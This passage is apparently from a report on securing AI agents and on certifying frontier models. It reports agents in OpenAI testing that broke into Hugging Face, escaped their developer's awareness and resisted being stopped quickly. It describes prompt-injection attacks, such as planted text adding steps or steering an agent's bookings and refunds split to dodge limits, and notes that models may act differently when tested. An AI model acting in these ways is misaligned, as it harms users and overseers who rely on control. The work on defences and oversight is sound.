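CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps such text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). One model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a short program, for example "read the complaint, find the order number, look up the order, refund the account that paid". A second model, which has no tools, reads the complaint and returns the order number. Separate software runs the program. The hidden sentence can't add a step because the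 planning model never receives it.

An attacker could still corrupt a value instead of the plan, such as by supplying a false account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call. The shop could then refuse to send a refund to any account number that came from a customer's message.

This separation suits tasks that the model can plan in advance. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a coworker's email. The planning model can't write that program without knowing what the email contains. Progent lets the agent read the email and then request wider permissions, but the request needs approval.

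### Attacks blocked, tasks completed and time added

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, plan household tasks for a robot and drive cars. Shi and colleagues used two standard tests of indirect prompt injection, AgentDojo and ASB. AgentDojo simulates banking, office work, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, and ASB covers ten other scenarios.

| Test | Unsafe outcomes without the gate | With the gate | Ordinary tasks completed | Added delay |
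|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0 to 79% of dangerous instructions carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% | Fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | Roughly unchanged | Not reported |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% | Roughly unchanged | Not reported |

For code, Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90 per cent of unsafe programs. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The reported figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the relevant flaw, which leaves 333 flagged of 364, or 91 per cent. In one of the remaining categories, flaws that leak secrets indirectly, the rules caught only 3 of 25.

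AgentSpec took about 3 milliseconds to check a program, while the agent's whole task took 25 seconds on average, so the check hardly slows the agent down. Progent is probably slower, because it runs a language model after each tool call to check whether the rules need updating.

The results are good, but they come from the designers' own tests. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested them against. Their tests show that the language can express such rules, but they don't show whether a company would think of them beforehand.

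Progent's main results also don't measure the effect of its solver's guarantee, because the software approved every wider set of rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. Only 1 per cent of attacks succeeded, partly because the model that wrote the rules seldom proposed dangerous ones. When the first list of rules stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5 per cent succeeded. When Shi and colleagues instead rejected every wider set, fewer attacks succeeded than with automatic approval.

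Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models resist planted instructions better even without a gate. AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8 per cent of cases without a gate and 0.5 per cent with Progent. But agents in 2026 are also much more persistent when blocked. Neither set of tests included an agent that was trying to get past the gate.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Shi and colleagues, however, write that CaMeL makes agents less useful and requires developers to rebuild them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of agents, predicts that this loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible, since a planning model that writes better programs relies less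 on data it can't read. Better planning would not help, though, when the steps of a task are in an email that the planning model can't read.

### When a valid payment buys the wrong thing

Payment companies are building their own checks for agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, which limit a user's authorisation to specific actions, such as spending up to $600 on a flight to Boston. When an agent makes a payment, systems from Visa and Mastercard confirm which agent it is and that the user authorised it. Coinbase's x402 carries out payments between machines.

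None of them establishes whether the agent bought the right thing, according to de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*. In one of their examples, an AI travel agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. The user had authorised the purchase, the payment was valid and the airline was honest, but the tickets are useless. A mistyped share order that passes a depository's tests has the same problem.

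RAILS is their proposal for judging the work before the payment becomes final. If the furniture shop had hired an outside agent to inspect returned goods for a fee, it would work roughly like this:

1. The shop and the agent's owner sign an *obligation*, which sets out the task, what counts as success and which kinds of evidence are acceptable.
2. The agent does the inspection, and the software collects evidence, such as photographs, the warehouse's receipt and the agent's own report.
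3. Several independent checkers assess the evidence. Some are simple programs, some are language models and some may be people. Each has to declare which evidence it relied on.
4. The system combines their verdicts into a decision about whether the agent did the job, who was at fault if not, and what the loss was.
5. It then instructs a payment system to release the fee, refund it or impose a penalty. The instruction stays provisional until any time for appeal has passed.

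The system also keeps a record of each agent's reliability, which affects how closely it checks the next job.

Like delivery versus payment, this makes one side's money depend on the other side's performance. But a securities depository can check its own ledger to see whether the shares have moved, while somebody has to judge whether an inspection was competent. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that language models are unreliable judges and treat their verdicts as only one signal. They guarantee that no significant payment will rest on evidence weaker than the obligation allows. If the shop has specified that the agent's own report isn't enough evidence, the agent can't collect its fee by claiming success, though a convincing photograph of the wrong table could still pass.

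RAILS also requires delayed payment. An inspection fee can be held in escrow for a week, but an airline usually wants its money immediately. For non-refundable tickets, the check would have to come before the booking, when there is less evidence to judge. If an agent deletes a database, withholding the fee doesn't restore the data.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, describe the payment protocols as existing infrastructure and RAILS, which their paper specifies, as the missing layer. AgentSpec and Progent are further along because developers can download their working code and add it to common agent software. Shi and colleagues ran Progent with several such products, but on test tasks rather than customers' work. EBL-Core has only its demonstration program.

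### Rules that are wrong or missing

AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule stops it, whereas Progent blocks any action its rules do not allow. Progent's approach is safer for refunds and other payments because an action is blocked if its rule is missing, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default.

Having a language model write the rules saves labour, but some of the rules miss unsafe actions and others block safe ones. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to write rules that stopped 87 per cent of risky code, but some protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones. For the household robot, a rule meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids banned pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Another rule did not block putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. In driving, o1's rules prevented lawbreaking in five of eight scenarios,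 while handwritten rules prevented it in all eight. One of o1's speed limits for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's results may loosen the rules during an update. With Progent's solver in place, looser rules should take effect only if someone approves them.

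Some harmful actions break no sensible rule. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. The agent has to be able to book hotels, so no limit on its tools would prevent this. EBL-Core has a similar gap. If the agent misreads the complaint and chooses the wrong order at the start, every later check can still pass because the refund matches that order.

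### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An agent that needs approval to refund $4,000 could instead make eight refunds of $500. A rule that checks only the current request would allow them all. The gate needs a running total of refunds, kept outside the agent. Schneider's monitors can use this kind of history.

EBL-Core checks one action at a time, but the recorded state can include the day's total. Suppose the shop allows $5,000 of refunds a day, and the gate approves two refunds of $4,000 each while the total is still zero. Paying one raises the total to $4,000. The state recorded in the other refund's permission is then out of date, so the payment software refuses that refund, and a new check shows that it would exceed the daily limit.

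Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds. Reading a customer's file and emailing a supplier are each harmless, but together they can leak the file. Progent can restrict who receives the email, but in Shi and colleagues' example the rule accepts any text in the message. CaMeL is stronger here because its tags follow the data. If only the shop's staff may read a customer's address, CaMeL can block an email to a supplier that contains it. AgentSpec's conditions can also check the agent's earlier steps, but they catch a harmful combination only if the person writing the rule thought of it.

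The problem gets harder when several agents share the work, since one can read the file and another can send the email. Shi and colleagues recommend putting a single gate around the whole group if all the agents act for the same user. With a separate gate for each agent, no gate would have the full history. In their test with a coordinator and six specialist agents, a single gate stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. *FORGE*, another 2026 system that Wu and colleagues describe, applies rules to the combined history of several agents.

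### People who approve without reading

All these designs send the hardest cases to a person. The shop's manager has to approve the $4,000 refund, and somebody has to approve Progent's wider rules. EBL-Core can prove that the manager approved this exact refund and that nobody altered it afterwards, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't determine whether the approval was informed.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated approver on AgentDojo. With one that accepted everything, attacks succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. The other reviewed the first set of rules and every later set that allowed more, never allowed payments to unrestricted recipients, and always rejected a malicious address, and no attacks succeeded. A busy manager is probably somewhere between the two, and may become less careful during the day. Clinicians dismissed from about half to nearly all of their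 drug-safety alerts, and an agent's approval requests could easily become as routine.

Asking for approval less often should help. Only 6 per cent of Progent's rule changes in AgentDojo needed approval. But a company whose agents produced 500 changes a day would still get 30 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, the reviewer would see one about once a month, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. False alarms also get reviewers into the habit of approving requests. When Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs that AgentSpec had flagged, they judged 58 harmless and let them run. A programmer with a deadline might have let through many more than these researchers, who examined each program carefully.

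The scope of each approval also matters. A manager who approves a refund permits one payment and can check it against the warehouse record, while a user who approves a wider rule in Progent permits every later action that fits it and may have to work out what those actions could be. Progent interrupts people less often partly because each approval covers more, so a careless approval can do more damage. For large payments, it seems better to ask the manager to approve the exact payment and to show the evidence beside it. The shop could let small refunds through automatically under a daily limit, so that approval requests stay rare enough for the manager to read them.

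## Should an AI model be certified before it is trained or released?

A gate on refunds protects a shop that has already connected a model to its payment system. It could not have helped in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Some legislators and AI companies therefore want to require developers to get permission before they release a powerful model, or even before they train it.

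Certifying a model before training would require different evidence from certifying it before release. Examiners can test a finished model, but before training they would have to judge the developer's plans, the security of its computers and its forecasts from smaller models. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them to the public, so a rule that applied only to release would not cover that use.

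### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear facilities

In the United States, a company needs separate permissions to try a new drug on people and to sell it. For a trial, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it has to wait for the FDA's approval. A similar system for AI could apply the trial rule to training and internal use, and require approval before release.

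The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA has most power before a drug goes on sale, because the company can't earn anything from the drug until it satisfies the agency. The company also has to pay for the evidence, so the approval requirement produces knowledge that might not otherwise exist.

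An aviation-style regulator would license the developer as well as the product, and could order repairs afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. A current bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up safeguards (Kyler, 2026, *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*).

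The third proposal is to sort models by hazard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories take six months to define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The policy paper, which circulated in Washington in November, names no author or publisher, so readers can't tell whose interests it serves.

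The paper borrows the idea from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories depend on how far the harm from an uncontrolled release could reach. A release could cause serious harm beyond the site in Category 1, across the site in Category 2, and only close to the accident in Category 3. Staff can usually assign a facility to one of the lower categories based on the amount of each radioactive substance in the building.

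AI has no such inventory to weigh. The computing used in training is the easiest thing to count. The rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply above 10²⁵ calculations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. But computing is a measure of effort, and better methods let later developers get the same dangerous ability with less of it. The unsigned paper instead proposes testing its levels against real incidents. That is sensible, but it leaves agencies to decide how to measure the hazard, which is the hardest part.

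### Inspectors who stay on site

The unsigned paper also proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models, an arrangement modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal on 30 November, calling for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

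The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. These federal employees can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice. They may stay at one site for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They watch the plant's work and read its records but don't operate the reactor. They report to the NRC, which can fine the company or order a shutdown.

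An NRC inspector who finds a broken emergency generator can point to a limit and a repair deadline in the plant's licence. An evaluator at an AI company has no comparable document, except perhaps the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. The company can also withdraw access from an evaluator it has invited. The unsigned paper proposes federal examiners, which would solve the access problem. Its hazard levels would provide the missing document if they came with precise safeguards. The paper doesn't explicitly give examiners the power to halt a training run.

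Embedded evaluators would still learn things that outsiders can't. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. An embedded evaluator could have noticed in early July that OpenAI's leaders did not know how far their agents' communication had gone.

### What binds developers in December 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires approval before a developer trains or releases a general-purpose model. China comes closer. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, though much of the testing concerns forbidden content.

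| Measure | What it asks of developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation. For the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes, the European Commission's |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proof before sale that the system meets the rules, from December 2027 | Yes, national authorities' |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
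| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for the government before release | None in the order |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal and outside audits | No |

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order safety measures, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have to notify the Commission of their most powerful models, but they don't have to wait for permission.

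The EU regulates particular uses of AI separately. Before a company sells software for hiring or credit scoring, it will have to show that the software meets requirements on data, records and human oversight, although it can usually make the assessment itself. In July 2026 an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval.

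American states have gone further than Congress. California's law makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. In November a panel that advises California's governor recommended an emergency shutdown power, compulsory testing by outside auditors and licences for those auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

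At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September Trump also signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

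The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, writes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days last summer. She thinks companies probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. The federal government can therefore stop a model in some circumstances, but there are no published criteria that a developer could meet beforehand.

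The tests under the executive order are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres make an independent assessment first. De Mooy accepts that the test questions should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export rules have long done this for encryption by stating the key length that brings a product under control.

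### Who would have to prove what?

Bills that sound alike can differ on whether the developer or the government bears the burden of proof. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

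This default resembles the FDA's rule for starting a drug trial, not its rule for selling a drug. It protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but it also lets a model through unexamined if the agency is overwhelmed. Reactor designers make the opposite choice when they have the control rods drop and shut the reactor down if the power fails. Legislators who worry about delay could keep the strict default and pay for more examiners.

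A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October would require the government to justify blocking a model. The government could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* adds that the Commerce Department would need a judge's order.

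There are good reasons to involve a judge, since an official who could shut down a company's product without one might do it for political reasons. But the draft creates an emergency power to withdraw a model, not a licence, so a model stays on the market when there is uncertainty about it, whereas a licensing system would keep it off.

Amodei's November proposals are stricter. They include mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still opposes a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

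The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Maria Cantwell could chair the Senate's commerce committee. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan for federal standards and independent audits before models are released. But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

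### Conditions that a company sets for itself

Without a licensing requirement, developers set most of the conditions on training themselves. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

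This is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the condition then lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A precondition that the company can rewrite also fails Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor.

California's law reduces this problem a little. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes and explain any important changes to it. The state can therefore penalise a developer for violating its current framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one.

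Company rules do sometimes stop work on a model. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI itself decides whether the model has passed.

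In September OpenAI proposed that developers complete a *safety case* before training at the frontier. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not damage anything outside the company. It could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The model cannot reach the internet. The evidence might be a map of every connection, and the results of attempts to break out.
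2. Monitors will notice an attempt in time. To check this, staff could plant fake attempts and count how many the monitors catch.
3. Staff can stop the run before it does harm. Timed drills would show how long that takes.

A reviewer can challenge each claim. The third would have looked weak on 20 September, when OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run after its monitor raised the alarm. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape. This is useful evidence for the first claim, though a failed escape doesn't prove that no route exists.

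A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. Regulators who require safety cases therefore need reviewers with the time to examine them and the authority to reject them.

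### Certifying a model or certifying a system

The FAA certifies software only as part of an aircraft, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain why this practice is awkward to apply to general-purpose models. An engineer first describes the environment in which a system will work, then lists what could go wrong there and sets requirements to prevent it. The developer of a general model can't do this properly, because the same model may write advertisements, read X-rays or run a warehouse, so the companies that build products with the model have to do it.

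Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a business or a fraudster. The harm comes from the link in the email and what the recipient does next. The model may have access to neither, so a certificate for the model alone could not cover that harm.

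But some properties of a component can still be worth certifying. Bloomfield and Rushby compare software to the metal in an aircraft part, which must be good quality whatever the part is for. A certificate might similarly cover how well a model resists planted instructions, or how often it exceeds its authority in a standard test. A hospital would still have to show that its own product was safe, but it would start with better information about the model.

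The analogy fits training better than release. A model in training runs on the developer's own computers, with known connections and known staff. An examiner can list the hazards of that setting and test the barriers without knowing what customers will later do with the model. Nuclear hazard categories also apply to a facility and what it holds. A licence to run large training computers would therefore be closer to established practice than a certificate that a general-purpose model is safe.

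Zietsman suggests certifying the documents that govern an AI agent, such as its system prompt, instead of the model. He accepts that aviation's software standard does not work for models, but these documents are ordinary text that does not change while someone checks it. He would require each document to define success, state how people will verify the results and specify when its authority expires.

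A document that only told the furniture shop's refund agent to "check refunds carefully" would fail. An acceptable document would set the refund limit, name the record that proves a manager's approval, and require a new review whenever the shop changes the model or its returns policy. Zietsman examined nine regulated sectors and found no rule for AI documents equivalent to aviation's requalification rule in any of them.

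His companion study found that 37 per cent of such documents fell below his quality threshold, though he also promotes the framework that sets it. The idea takes little effort to apply and would probably catch careless instructions. But it doesn't make a model follow them, so even a complete document remains a policy. A complete document can also be wrong, as the 737 MAX's certification was about how quickly pilots would react. The idea may be most useful to the people who write gates, because a precise instruction is much easier to turn into a check.

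### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a regulator held an AI model to the standard it applies to aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The arithmetic is the same as for the runway images, so showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years with one copy of the model. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

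| Fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12 days |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, which an aircraft maker can't do with test aircraft. A million copies would finish the longest test in about four months. But running many copies also makes the target harder to meet in use. If 10,000 copies run continuously and each fails once in a million hours, one fails every 100 hours, or about every four days.

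The test hours also have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Failures are rarely independent, since every copy of a model might read the same malicious web page at the same time. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. When the developer retrains the model, the count of hours starts again unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

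Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that, without other evidence, a program that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. Aviation reaches its one-in-a-billion failure figures by combining tests with separate channels, readable code and an argument about how the parts can fail. Nobody can yet make the same kind of argument about a neural network's behaviour.

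Testing alone can therefore support a modest claim about a particular use, but it can't show that a general model will almost never cause a catastrophe. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* likewise says there is little prospect of truly certifying a model as "safe", and compares today's knowledge with that of aviation in the 1920s. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. If the worst failures of AI could be irreversible, as some critics fear, developers may not be able to learn the same way.

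### Cost and capture

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing for reasons beyond testing. They see it as an attempt to limit who can have powerful AI, and they expect such limits to become harder to enforce as costs fall and knowledge spreads. A licence would also favour the few companies that can afford the paperwork. If everyone depended on those companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone at once. They would rather strengthen the defences around AI, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws faster.

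Supporters answer the objection about cost by proposing thresholds. Anthropic's would exempt nearly every developer except the largest, which can afford an examination. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face also weakens the case for relying on downstream defences, because the agents responsible came from a leading company's own tests and got through such defences. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on enforcement abroad, since an American licence wouldn't bind a developer in another country.

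A harder objection is *capture*, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. The largest AI companies are already helping to write the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. It would also override state rules on audits and public disclosure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

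Payment can influence an auditor even without such a link, because the auditor wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Drug regulation has this problem too, as the FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees that companies pay.

Supporters of licensing mostly share this concern but draw a different conclusion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups told the Senate that the government must set binding standards itself because companies can't be trusted to. They argue that weak or absent rules leave companies in charge anyway. California's panel suggests that the state, not the developer, should assign auditors to developers and revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. Combined with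 a limit like the NRC's on how long an examiner stays at one company, these measures would remove some of the obvious incentives to be lenient.

A certification requirement wouldn't supply the examiners. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors of the American AI Security Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A regulator with too few experts would have to rely on the developers' own staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

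A delay can also harm the public, for example if a new model could help hospitals or software engineers find dangerous faults. Delay is easiest to justify for *open-weight* models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British regulation. If a model stays on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, so a regulator could reasonably allow an earlier release and keep the power to stop it.
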